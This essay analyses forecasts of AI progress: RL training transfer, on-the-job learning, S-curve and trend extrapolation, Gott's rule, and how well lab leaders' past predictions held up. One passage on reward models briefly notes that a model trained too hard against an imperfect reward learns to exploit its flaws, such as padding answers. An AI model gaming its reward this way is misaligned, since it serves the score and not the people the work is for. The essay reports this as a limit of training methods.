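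Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed experiment in *Where and What to Reward?*. They started each run from the same small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and trained it with RL on 5,000 prompts. They trained some versions on mathematics or questions from many subjects, and a program or a small model checked the final answers. They trained another on open-ended chat requests, and its replies were scored by a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices to predict which answer they would prefer. The table shows scores in per cent.

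| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics alone produced 45% of the gain that chat training did on the first chat test and 71% on the second, so skills transfer only partly. Adding more checkable questions doesn't seem to close the gap. Another model, General-Reasoner-4B, trained on 46 times as many and scored only 30.3 and 65.0 on the chat tests.

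The chat-trained model also became almost as good at mathematics as the maths-trained model, without ever being given a correct answer. This is good news for the labs, because they can train directly on open-ended work, using a reward model to score it, instead of relying on transfer from checkable tasks.

These results are weak evidence about frontier models, because Yin and colleagues used models with at most eight billion parameters, tested them on short conversations and had other AI models judge the replies. Giving a pleasant answer in a chat is also very different from making a scientific discovery. Five thousand mathematics problems can hardly have taught the model to program, so its coding scores probably rose because the training brought out an ability it already had from pre-training. If RL mostly works like that, it may do less for original research, which the model has had little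 chance to learn from existing text.

Reward models also limit how far present methods can go. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that a reward model is only as good as the people whose preferences it learned from. Non-experts can't certify expert work, let alone work better than any human's. A model trained too hard against an imperfect reward also learns to exploit its flaws, for instance by writing longer answers because raters tended to prefer them. For creative writing, *Writing-Zero* (2025) proposes a reward model that critiques two texts before choosing the better one. That may help with style, but the real test of a research plan is whether the research succeeds, which could take years to find out.

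Even when results can be checked, longer tasks are harder for an AI to learn from. Patel noted in June 2025 that an AI might have to work for two hours before anyone could see whether it had done a computer task correctly. If each attempt takes a hundred times as long, the same compute produces a hundredth as many scored attempts. Patel expected this to slow progress, but it hasn't yet done so on METR's software tasks, where the length of the tasks AI can complete has kept growing quickly.

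So labs can probably keep improving models at open-ended work, but more slowly than at software, and human raters may limit how good the models get. This might not look like a stall at first, because models would keep breaking records in mathematics and code while their judgment about what to work on improved much less.

### Learning on the job

Patel's own case for longer timelines is that language models don't learn on the job as employees do. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools from language models to tidy his transcripts and choose clips, and rated the models five out of ten at such tasks. A new employee might start at the same level but would know his taste and his audience after six months, while the model would still be at five.

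Patel compared teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing the result and adjusting. Users of a language model, he argued, can improve its instructions but can't make it learn from practice. They are like a teacher who sends each student away after the first mistake and writes notes for the next one, who has to play Charlie Parker from the notes alone, and no notes would be good enough for that. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. He thought that if progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear.

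Amodei answered in 2026 that powerful AI might not need this ability. A model already knows more about most subjects than any employee, and it learns a good deal from its context, the text it can take into account at one time. He told Patel that few people complain that a coding agent hasn't worked at the company for a year. The agent reads the code at the start of each task and picks up in minutes what might take a new engineer months. Patel replied that programmers are unusual because so much of what they need to know is written down in the code.

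Amodei compared a context of a million tokens to days or weeks of human learning, which is about right for words. A person who hears 150 words a minute for eight hours a day takes in a million tokens in 11 working days. But Epoch AI counts a second of video as about 30 tokens, so the same context holds only a little over nine hours of footage. Six months in an editing room, at eight hours a day, would come to more than 100 million tokens, over 100 times as much as the context holds.

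Amodei thinks longer contexts are an engineering problem. The model has to keep a working record of everything in its context, which takes a lot of chip memory, and it has to train on long texts as well as read them. Patel said context lengths had stayed roughly the same for about two years and that people found models got worse when the context was very long. Amodei attributed such problems to using models on longer texts than they had trained on. He also saw a good chance that within a year or two labs would develop true continual learning, in which a single model keeps learning as it works.

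Labs pay for special training environments in which models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. The argument leaves out the possibility that varied practice is how a model becomes a good general learner. Amodei expects this to happen, as it did with text between GPT-1 and GPT-2. A direct test would be whether models that have practised in more environments also learn unfamiliar programs faster.

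Notes can also do more than the saxophone example suggests. Nvidia's AVO system relied partly on a lasting memory for its perfect score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Even so, written notes may work for software and games but not for an editor's taste.

Amodei's definition of powerful AI allows for gaps, so a system could meet it without being able to learn on the job. Hassabis's definition of AGI requires that ability.

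### Is an idea missing?

Hassabis has named the gaps more precisely than most. At Davos in January 2026 he listed learning from a few examples, continual learning, better long-term memory, and improved reasoning and planning, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. In April he still named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning, according to Tom's Guide. Yet by October he had brought his forecast forward to 2028 or 2029. He evidently thinks that researchers will either find the missing pieces soon or need fewer of them than he had thought.

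Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the whole approach is wrong. In his view, language models have done well because language is easy. He said at Davos that they can pass the bar exam, but there are still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. He argued that to plan, an agent must predict the consequences of its actions, which requires a model of the world that no system can learn from text alone. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded a company to build such models from video, so he has a stake in this argument, as the lab leaders do in theirs.

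LeCun's examples are stronger against a definition of AGI that includes physical skill than against Amodei's, which covers work that an AI can do through a computer. An agent that completes half of the software tasks that take a person 12 hours must be able to predict what its changes will do, at least inside a computer.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own lab, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that AI was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. His reason was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A month earlier Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, said on the same podcast that AGI was still a decade away. He called the remaining problems tractable but difficult. Both men helped build early models at OpenAI, so their doubts are unlikely to come from misunderstanding the technology.

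Amodei agrees it is puzzling that models need trillions of words, far more than any person ever sees. He told Patel that training may fall between human learning and evolution, because people are born with brains that evolution has already shaped, while a network starts from random values. He guessed that the difference "may not matter". If he is right, labs have to supply the extra data only once, which they can do. The need for so much data would still matter for skills in which little data exists, such as a new branch of science or the habits of a particular office.

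Missing ideas might delay AGI by only a few years. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, nearly two years after GPT-4, and Patel takes this as a sign that even ideas that look simple afterwards take a long time to get working. Suppose two ideas are missing, each takes two years to find on average, and success is equally likely in any month. The average wait is four years if the second idea depends on the first, and three if labs can look for both at once. Labs may already be partway through the search, and present methods would keep improving other abilities in the meantime. On these assumptions, human-level AI could still arrive around 2030. A wait of several decades would require ideas that are much harder to find than reasoning models were.

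Nobody knows whether human-level AI needs new ideas, or how hard they would be to find. Epoch AI observes that once models start to make progress on a kind of task, more compute usually brings further gains, but until then nobody can tell how much compute they will need. In September 2025 it gave proving a substantial new mathematical theorem as an example of a task without visible progress. A year later OpenAI was citing work on old mathematical problems as evidence of how capable Astra was.

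### Earlier announcements of a wall

People have announced the end of AI progress several times since 2022, and each time models have kept improving. But critics who say AI has "hit a wall" don't all mean the same thing, and some of their narrower claims have proved more accurate.

In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Gary Marcus argued that neural networks were suited to jobs where rough results would do, that making them bigger would not give them real understanding, and that researchers should combine them with older methods based on explicit symbols and rules. The essay was wrong as a forecast that progress would soon stop. GPT-4, released a year later, was plainly better than its predecessor, and the time horizon then grew almost 700-fold from GPT-4 to Astra.

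Marcus was closer to the truth about reliability. According to the rough fit to OpenAI's data, the 80% horizon for its research tasks has barely moved since March 2026. Today's agents also write and run programs to check their work, which a defender of Marcus's essay could call adding symbols and rules. But they gained this ability mainly through more training of the kind Marcus doubted.

In late 2024 several news outlets reported that larger pre-trained models were disappointing the labs building them. Epoch AI tested this claim on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Many reviewers thought the model a small improvement for its expense. It scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 26% higher on hard mathematics problems. Across many models, a tenfold increase in compute had recently brought gains of 14% and 19% on the same tests. At those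 rates, GPT-4.5's gains matched what about 25 times as much compute would be expected to bring, so Epoch AI judged it roughly on trend.

Each further gain of that size requires another 25-fold increase, which soon becomes very expensive. The reports may have been accurate about the mood inside the labs, but they were much less useful as a forecast. Over the next year and a half, the best SWE-bench score rose from about 50% to near the maximum. Much of that gain came from RL and from letting models reason for longer, which were only just becoming central to the labs' work when the reports appeared. Somebody who had bet only against larger pre-trained models would therefore not clearly have lost.

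GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025 because they had expected a leap like the one to GPT-4, and some took its reception as proof that scaling had ended. METR's measurements are evidence against that. GPT-5's time horizon was more than three times that of the leading model six months earlier, and Astra's, 13 months later, was 11 times GPT-5's. There was no obvious change of method this time, since according to Amodei both RL and pre-training kept producing gains. GPT-5 looked like a stall mainly because it followed a series of intermediate models, so users compared it with a model only a few months old.

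This record is a good reason to distrust the next announcement of a stall if it rests on one model or on users' impressions. It is weaker evidence that present methods will reach human level. In the clearest case, at the end of 2024, a new method was ready just as gains from the old one were getting expensive, and labs may not have another ready next time. Most of the tests that proved the critics wrong also have answers that a program can check.

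### What would indicate a plateau now?

A convincing plateau would have to appear at more than one lab and last through several training runs, since a single flat result could come from a fault. It would also have to happen while compute was still growing, because a shortage of chips could also cause a slowdown.

METR's time horizon offers a rough way to tell a limit in present methods from a shortage of chips. A horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 would reach 320 hours a year later if it doubled every four months. If compute growth had halved from the start and the horizon doubled every eight months, it would still reach about 113 hours. A lack of chips would be hard to blame for a horizon that stayed near 40 hours, even if METR's estimate were off by a factor of two. METR would also need enough tasks that take people several weeks, because models that can already do most of the tasks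 in a test can look as if they have stopped improving.

OpenAI has promised to publish its progress on perplexity, which could help identify the cause of a stall. If larger training runs no longer improved the prediction of text, then scaling would have stopped working or the useful data would have run out. If prediction kept improving but models got no better at real work, the training objective would be the more likely cause.

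Headline benchmarks might not show a plateau in judgment. In November METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and in an Anthropic experiment models rarely improved on a researcher's next step when it was already a good one. If both results were the same at the end of 2027, after another eightfold rise in the software horizon, that would be strong evidence that skills from checkable tasks were not carrying over to judgment. To test learning on the job, a company could compare an agent that had worked with one team for six months to a fresh copy of the same model. If the experienced agent did no better, even with all its notes, Patel's objection would still stand.

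## When can a steady trend be trusted to continue?

A plateau in AI progress would become clear only after it had lasted a while, but forecasters have to decide now how far to extend the trend. The history of other technologies suggests trusting a well-established trend for a few more years, with wide margins of error, unless somebody knows of a specific cause that will end it sooner. Sceptics often point out that every exponential becomes an S-curve, which rises faster and faster, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. They are right that nothing grows forever, but this doesn't show when growth will slow, so it is less useful to forecasters than the historical record.

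### Why an S-curve gives no date

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve. If y is the quantity that grows and L is its ceiling, then

growth rate of y = k(1 − y/L)

where k is the growth rate at the very start. When y is 1% of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 1%, and at 10% of the ceiling it has slowed by only 10%. At half the ceiling the growth rate is half of k. This is the inflection point, after which y gains less each month than it did the month before.

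Here is what that means for a time horizon that doubles every four months at first:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Current doubling time | Time left until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 months | 27 months |
| 5% | 4.2 months | 17 months |
| 10% | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| 25% | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 8.0 months | None |

If Astra's horizon of 40 hours is 10% of the ceiling, horizons would level off at 400 hours, far short of a work-year. If it is only 1% of the ceiling, they could reach 4,000 hours, or two work-years. The doubling time today would be 4.4 months in the first case and 4.0 in the second, a difference too small for anyone to measure. A researcher who co-wrote the original time-horizon study, writing for METR (2026), warned that many people overstate the precision of its measurements.

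Real S-curves also don't have to be logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) replaces the term 1 − y/L with a general damping term that can take many shapes. Early data are enough to estimate k well, but they contain little information about the damping, which has hardly begun to act. In one of the paper's examples, growth is exactly exponential until y reaches half the ceiling, then starts to slow. Two such curves with ceilings ten times apart are identical until the lower one reaches half its ceiling, so even perfect measurements couldn't distinguish them before then. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* compares five curves with the same starting value and the same initial growth. Four level off at ceilings between 0.5 and 2, and the fifth never levels off.

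Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, tested a much easier case, where the forecaster already knows the curve is logistic. He generated 16 slightly noisy points from a curve with a ceiling of 1 and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. With data that stopped at or before the inflection point, the software failed to find an answer. When the data extended to 88% of the ceiling, the estimates still ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. They became fairly good, between 0.90 and 1.18, only when the data extended to 95% of the ceiling.

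Sandberg and colleagues show that when forecasters fit a curve to early data, they usually place the inflection point close to the date of the forecast, and often put the ceiling at about twice the current level. These estimates tend to be wrong. Oil is a well-known example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Since then, other forecasters have repeatedly announced that the peak was near, while production kept rising.

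Modis (2007) fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue, and got very different forecasts. He preferred the cumulative fit and thought Microsoft might already have taken in half the revenue it ever would. It has since taken in several times its total revenue up to then.

### Bends that forecasters announced too early

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) gives further cases. The United Nations has repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they then kept falling. The International Energy Agency has repeatedly forecast in its annual *World Energy Outlook* that solar installations would level off, but they have kept growing. Birth rates must stop falling eventually, and Alexander notes that South Korea's may have done so in 2025. He criticizes forecasters for assuming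 that a trend will level off just when they are making their forecast.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which he ranks first, fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the last from November 2025. The estimated inflection point is 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to slow.

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. The best horizons around June 2025 were between an hour and a half and two and a quarter hours, so an inflection point then implies a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. METR's larger task set raised GPT-5's score by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about five to seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the study, had a horizon of 12 hours. METR's most cautious re-estimate for that model, 5 hours 20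 minutes, would still fit under the raised ceiling, but Astra's 40 hours does not.

Ge and colleagues also tried a more elaborate model, in which a horizon is the product of an AI's basic ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They estimated that basic ability had passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. This forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off. METR's published trend at the time, a doubling every seven months, would have taken horizons from GPT-5's 3 hours 34 minutes to about 13 hours by September. Astra's horizon was three times that, so both forecasts were too low, and the S-curve forecast was further off.

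The study's case for an early bend was weak from the start. Ge and colleagues tested their curves only on the data they had used to fit them, and acknowledged that comparing their errors with METR's was unfair because the two fits minimise different things. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues' single S-curve minimises errors in the horizon itself, which gives the newest models nearly all the influence. Missing GPT-5's horizon by 5% affects the S-curve fit more than missing GPT-4's by a factor of two.

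They did not claim a rigorous forecast, though, and called continued exponential growth plausible. A conference version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but the aim stated in its abstract is still to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. They also make a good argument that doesn't depend on when the curve bends. If each new method improves AI along an S-curve and the gains multiply, a series of such methods can look like one long exponential. The growth then lasts only as long as researchers keep finding new methods, and the past curve can't show whether they will.

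*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a slowdown in progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Yearly gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual R&D spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But no model can score more than 100%, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached the maximum.

Alexander chose his cases because the forecasters had been wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often people are right when they predict that a trend will bend. For that we need a set of trends chosen without regard to how they turned out.

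### How well past trends have predicted the future

The best evidence comes from hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They estimated each trend from six years of data at a time and forecast up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts to check.

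They assume that the logarithm of a cost changes by a steady amount each year, plus a random shock that permanently shifts the line. The expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is then proportional to

τ + τ²/m

where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from the shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from errors in the estimated slope, which matter more the further it is extended. With six years of data m is 5, so the typical error is twice as large three years ahead as one year ahead, five times as large at ten years, and nine times as large at 20. The actual errors grew much as the formula predicts, although they were larger overall because a shock in one year tended to carry over into the next.

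Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in cost forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Costs fell faster than expected about as much as they fell more slowly. Over longer periods, they found some evidence that progress was slower than the trend had implied. The result for shorter periods is fairly good news for anyone who extends the AI trend by three or even ten years, since the forecasts should have been too optimistic if trends generally tended to flatten.

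Their formula also gives a rough margin of error for AI dates. Transistor prices fell by about 0.50 a year on a logarithmic scale, and the yearly shocks had a typical size of 0.24, or 48% of the yearly progress. If shocks to METR's time horizon are the same share of its yearly progress, then with seven years of data, a date three years away would have a typical error of about one year, or 15 months after allowing for shocks that carry over. A milestone that the trend puts in September 2029 would have roughly a one-in-three chance of arriving outside the period from mid-2028 to the end of 2030. If the shocks were instead about as large as the yearly progress, as they were for DNA sequencing, the typical error would be about two and a half years.

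Even these margins may be too narrow for AI. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly improved over the whole period, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which to leave out. The remaining trends were also much slower than AI's. Most costs fell by 10% a year or less, and even solar modules took 57 years to become 2,330 times cheaper. METR's horizon grew almost 700-fold in three and a half years. If trends tend to bend after a certain amount of improvement rather than a certain number of years, forecasting three more years of AI progress could be as risky as forecasting several decades of solar prices.

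Forecasting progress from its causes instead of from time alone isn't necessarily more accurate. Under Wright's law, a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on this law with those based on time alone, and found that both usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Similarly, while training compute grows steadily, a chart of AI capability against compute may add little to a chart of capability against time. It becomes useful when a forecaster has separate reasons to expect compute growth to change.

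Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, is a clear case of a trend that broke. Intel's chips went from 5 million cycles a second in 1978 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling about every 2.8 years. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 billion in short bursts, an increase of about 60%. At the earlier rate, the speed would have risen more than a hundredfold in that time.

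Clock speeds stalled because of heat. Engineers had been able to lower the voltage as transistors shrank, so chips could run faster without getting much hotter. In the mid-2000s they could hardly lower it further, because too much current leaked through the tiny transistors. But they could still fit more transistors on a chip, and used them to build several processors that work side by side. Both trends had looked steady for decades, yet a forecaster who extended transistor counts would have done well, while one who extended clock speeds would have been wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred. METR's horizon could likewise stop growing while other measures of AI kept rising, or keep growing after more important progress had stopped.

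Aircraft speed records have risen both faster and slower than past trends predicted. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), in 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, reached a speed that the earlier trend would have produced 19 years later. The average yearly gain then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour, so a forecaster extending the trend in 1955 would have guessed far too low for the next two decades. But the record has stood at about 2,200 miles per hour since 1976, so a forecast made the same way in the early 1970s would have been far too high for the next five decades.

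AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 20 contained sudden jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It had chosen trends that looked likely to contain jumps and did not count stalls, so we can't infer from this whether trends more often speed up or slow down. But a forecast that allows only for a slowdown leaves out sudden jumps, which have happened many times.

### Damped trends

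A forecaster who distrusts a trend but can't say when it will end can assume that it fades gradually. In damped-trend forecasting, she multiplies the growth by a fixed factor at every step. With a factor of 0.9, the first step adds 0.9 of the usual growth, the second 0.81, and the third about 0.73. Over ten steps, the total is about 5.9 steps' worth of growth instead of 10, and it never exceeds 9 no matter how far ahead she forecasts.

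Damped trends have done well in forecasting competitions, in which organisers test many methods on the same data and hold back the later values. In the M3 competition, which published its results in 2000, they were more accurate on average than undamped trends across 3,003 series, mostly from business and economics. One reason is that a few good years can look like a lasting trend, and damping limits the error when the growth doesn't last.

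If Astra's 40-hour horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach a work-year in July 2028. If each four-month step adds only 0.9 times as much growth as the one before, the horizon will reach a work-year in October 2029 and never get much beyond ten work-years. If growth shrinks by that factor only once a year, the date is November 2028. The same damping factor can therefore delay the milestone by 4 months or by 15, depending on how often the forecaster applies it, and there is too little data on AI to determine how often that should be.

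The competition record is also only loosely relevant to AI. M3's forecasts covered at most six years, and few business series have grown as AI has. Farmer and Lafond's results are more relevant, and they show no significant fading within 11 years. A damped trend is a sensible way to describe a mild slowdown, but the evidence from technology doesn't justify using it as the main forecast.

### What the age of a trend can tell us

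Suppose we know nothing about a trend except how long it has lasted. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for such cases in 1993. It assumes that we are looking at a random moment in the trend's life, so the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the trend is t years old, it will last at least T more years only if that fraction is no more than t/(t + T). The probability of this is

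P(at least T more years) = t/(t + T)

The probability is one half when T equals t, so the median forecast is that a trend will last as long again as it already has. Alexander applies the same rule, which he calls Lindy's Law, to the scaling era. He dates the era from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and calculates a 22% chance that it ends within two years. The median remaining life is another seven years. Alexander describes this as the life expected "on average", but the average under this rule is infinite because the rule gives a small probability to extremely long lives.

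The rule gives a 70% chance of three more years if the trend began seven years ago, and 82% if it began 14 years ago. Somebody has to choose the starting date, and there are several reasonable candidates:

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | 3 more years | 5 more years | 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom (2012) | 14 years | 82% | 74% | 58% |
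| GPT-2, the first model on METR's chart (2019) | 7 years | 70% | 58% | 41% |
| The first models trained to reason at length (2024) | 2 years | 40% | 29% | 17% |

These starting points belong to different trends. The third row applies to the recent fast pace, which began around 2024. If that pace ends, progress won't necessarily stall, since horizons might go back to doubling every seven months. So someone could, without contradicting themselves, give the fast pace a 40% chance of lasting three more years and the slower, older trend a 70% chance. The lab leaders' nearest dates depend mainly on the fast pace, which has the shorter record.

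The rule also implies a break rate, the probability that a trend breaks in a given year if it hasn't broken before. For a seven-year-old trend, the break rate over the next three years is 12.5%, then 11%, then 10%. It falls because each year the trend survives is evidence that it is durable.

The rule's main weakness is its assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment. Sandberg and colleagues say the rule can estimate the date of an inflection point when the starting time is known, but they advise caution and cite two critiques by the physicist Carlton Caves. People notice AI because it has recently improved very fast, so they aren't looking at the trend at a random moment. If booms attract the most attention shortly before they end, the rule will overestimate how much longer they will last.

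### When knowledge of causes should replace the rule

Gott's rule would give a seven-year-old a 70% chance of living three more years and a 90-year-old a 97% chance. We reject both numbers because we know how long people usually live. Forecasters should likewise abandon the rule when they have good information about what drives a trend or what will stop it.

Sometimes this information shows the level at which a trend will end, but not when it will get there. In a simple model of an epidemic, if each infected person infects three others in a population without immunity, the disease begins to decline once two-thirds of the population has been infected. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out that we can calculate this threshold even when early case counts don't reveal when the turning point will come. Similarly, an engineer could have calculated roughly how fast aircraft could go with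 the existing kinds of engine. Astral Codex Ten adds that an economist might have predicted that no government would pay to develop something faster.

We know less about what drives AI progress, but what we do know should still change the rule's estimates. The rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 41% chance of lasting ten more years. That is too high a chance for progress continuing at its recent pace, because the world can't afford to keep tripling its AI compute far into the 2030s, and only much faster progress in algorithms could compensate. The rule's 12.5% chance of a break in the next year may also be too high, because labs have already ordered most of the compute they will use in 2027. Most of the remaining risk for that year must come from a sudden shock, a long pause or a failure of present methods.

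Alexander asks people who say the trend will stop to either explain their model of AI progress or accept the rule as a default. People who say it will continue face the same choice. Amodei gives some causal reasons for his confidence, but he admits that nobody knows why scaling works, so most of the evidence that it will keep working is still how long it has worked.

A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same risk twice. The rule covers every way a trend can end, including war, shortages and a failure of present methods. If she starts with the rule's 70% chance that the trend will last three more years and then subtracts a separate probability for each of these causes, her forecast will be too pessimistic. She can use the rule for the total risk and adjust it for what she knows, or estimate the known causes one by one and use the record only to judge how much to add for causes nobody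 has thought of.

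## How much weight do the leaders' own forecasts deserve?

Lab leaders see new models months before the public does, so a forecaster who can't tell when the trend will end has some reason to defer to them. But their record is better on the direction of progress than on dates. Amodei has foreseen several things that most people doubted, but his short-range dates have tended to be too early, and Elon Musk has repeatedly predicted AGI by dates that passed without it. The leaders' forecasts also rest largely on public trends, so a forecaster who extends METR's chart to 2028 and then grows more confident because Amodei gives a similar date has counted much of the same evidence twice.

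### Forecasts that have come due

Amodei's forecast for SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software bugs, was fairly accurate. In November 2024, when the best score was about 50%, he told Fridman "I think in another year we'll probably be at 90%", and added that it might take less. A year later the best published score was about 81%, from Claude Opus 4.5, so models had gained about 31 of the 40 points he expected. Scores were close to the maximum by June 2026, so his date was at most seven months too early.

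Amodei was also right in 2023, when he told Patel that in three years AI systems would be hard to tell from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed in 2026 that such systems existed but found the result unsatisfying, because he had assumed they would also automate much of white-collar work.

Amodei's best-known forecast did worse. On 10 March 2025, he said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Fortune (2025) took the first claim to cover all code produced by anyone, which is the natural reading, since he named no company.

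On that reading, his forecast was badly wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive had estimated the share at his company at about 30% in April 2025, and that a study in *Science* had found about 29% for Python functions by US programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Neither figure comes from the months named in the forecast, but the share would have had to triple almost immediately to reach 90% by September.

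A more charitable reading limits the forecast to Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, checked that version seven months after Amodei made the forecast. The answer depends on whether the count covers only merged code, which staff accept into the company's shared codebase, or also scripts that they run once and throw away.

| Date | Share written by AI | What it covers | Who gave it |
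|---|---|---|---|
| Before late February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code | Anthropic |
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic | Amodei |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Merged code | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | 70–90% | Code across the company | Spokesperson, in Fortune |
| May 2026 | More than 80% | Merged code | Anthropic |

If throwaway scripts count, Claude may have been writing close to 90% of Anthropic's code around the deadline. For merged code, Anthropic still reported only that the share was over 80% eight months later. It calls that figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and people didn't write all the remaining lines by hand.

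In October 2025 Amodei said that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams". In February 2026 he told Patel that it had come true "at least at some places". He also said he had made the forecast eight or nine months earlier, though it had been eleven.

Amodei complained to Patel that people thought he had meant companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. His complaint is fair, because when he made the forecast in 2025 he also said that programmers would still have to decide what the software should do. But even when the forecast is understood correctly, its date was wrong. The forum post *Dario Amodei*, which scores the forecast, calls it "False in the relevant sense" on the grounds that the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. A commenter replied that lines are a natural way to measure code, and that is probably what Amodei meant.

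Redwood Research estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. If his median was four and a half months, he gave perhaps a 65% chance to success within six months and 35% to a miss. A sceptic who gave the miss an 80% chance assigned it 2.3 times as much probability. Somebody who had trusted the two equally should now favour the sceptic by about 70 to 30. That is a real penalty, but one such miss isn't a reason to ignore all of Amodei's other forecasts.

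The dates Anthropic forecast for powerful AI are now arriving, but the company's wording of the forecast varied within a single week. In its submission to the White House on 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". When it announced the submission publicly, it wrote that it expected such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Four days after the submission, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that such systems would take another two, three or maybe four years, and put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent".

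The forecast in the announcement will probably turn out wrong. Amodei (2026) wrote in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws continued for "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. That is about a year later than the date in the announcement, but still within the range he gave the Council, which was two to four years from March 2025. The submission gave only an earliest possible date, so it can hardly turn out wrong.

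OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built the "research intern" it had planned for that month. By its own measure, the company met a goal it had chosen and defined itself. The intern is meant to handle well-defined tasks lasting days, yet OpenAI's agents still failed most real research tasks of four to eight hours that autumn. They may do better on well-defined tasks, but outsiders can't check.

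Musk, who runs xAI, told *The New York Times* in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote that it would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. At Davos in January 2026 he said he expected this by the end of that year, or by 2027 at the latest. His date moved one to two years later in the 22 months between the last two forecasts. When a predicted date slips about as fast as time passes, we can learn very little from it, even if one of the forecasts eventually comes true.

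None of Hassabis's dates has arrived yet, but we can compare his forecasts with one another. He has moved them both earlier and later, which suggests that he is responding to evidence. But the middle of his range moved about four years in each direction within 21 months, which shows how imprecise each forecast was. His remark that he is "updating nearer and nearer" is odd, because a forecaster who expects to move his date closer next year should move it now.

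Amodei's two coding forecasts offer a crude way to adjust his other dates. SWE-bench scores took up to 1.6 times as long as he expected to reach 90%, and AI's share of Anthropic's merged code has taken about three times as long or more. He gave even odds that powerful AI would take one to three years from February 2026. Multiplying that range by 1.6 gives late 2027 to late 2030, and tripling it gives 2029 to 2035. Two forecasts about programming are weak evidence for adjusting his other dates, but even the longer range falls within the ten years in which he gives powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving.

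### What the leaders know that outsiders don't

Anthropic's staff could use its Mythos model about four months before the company released it. If horizons double every four months, staff see about one doubling before outsiders do. Going from Astra's 40-hour horizon to a work-year takes 5.6 doublings, so insiders have to extrapolate most of the way, like everyone else. Their advantage is greatest for forecasts a few months ahead, but Amodei got one of those wrong when he made a forecast about code.

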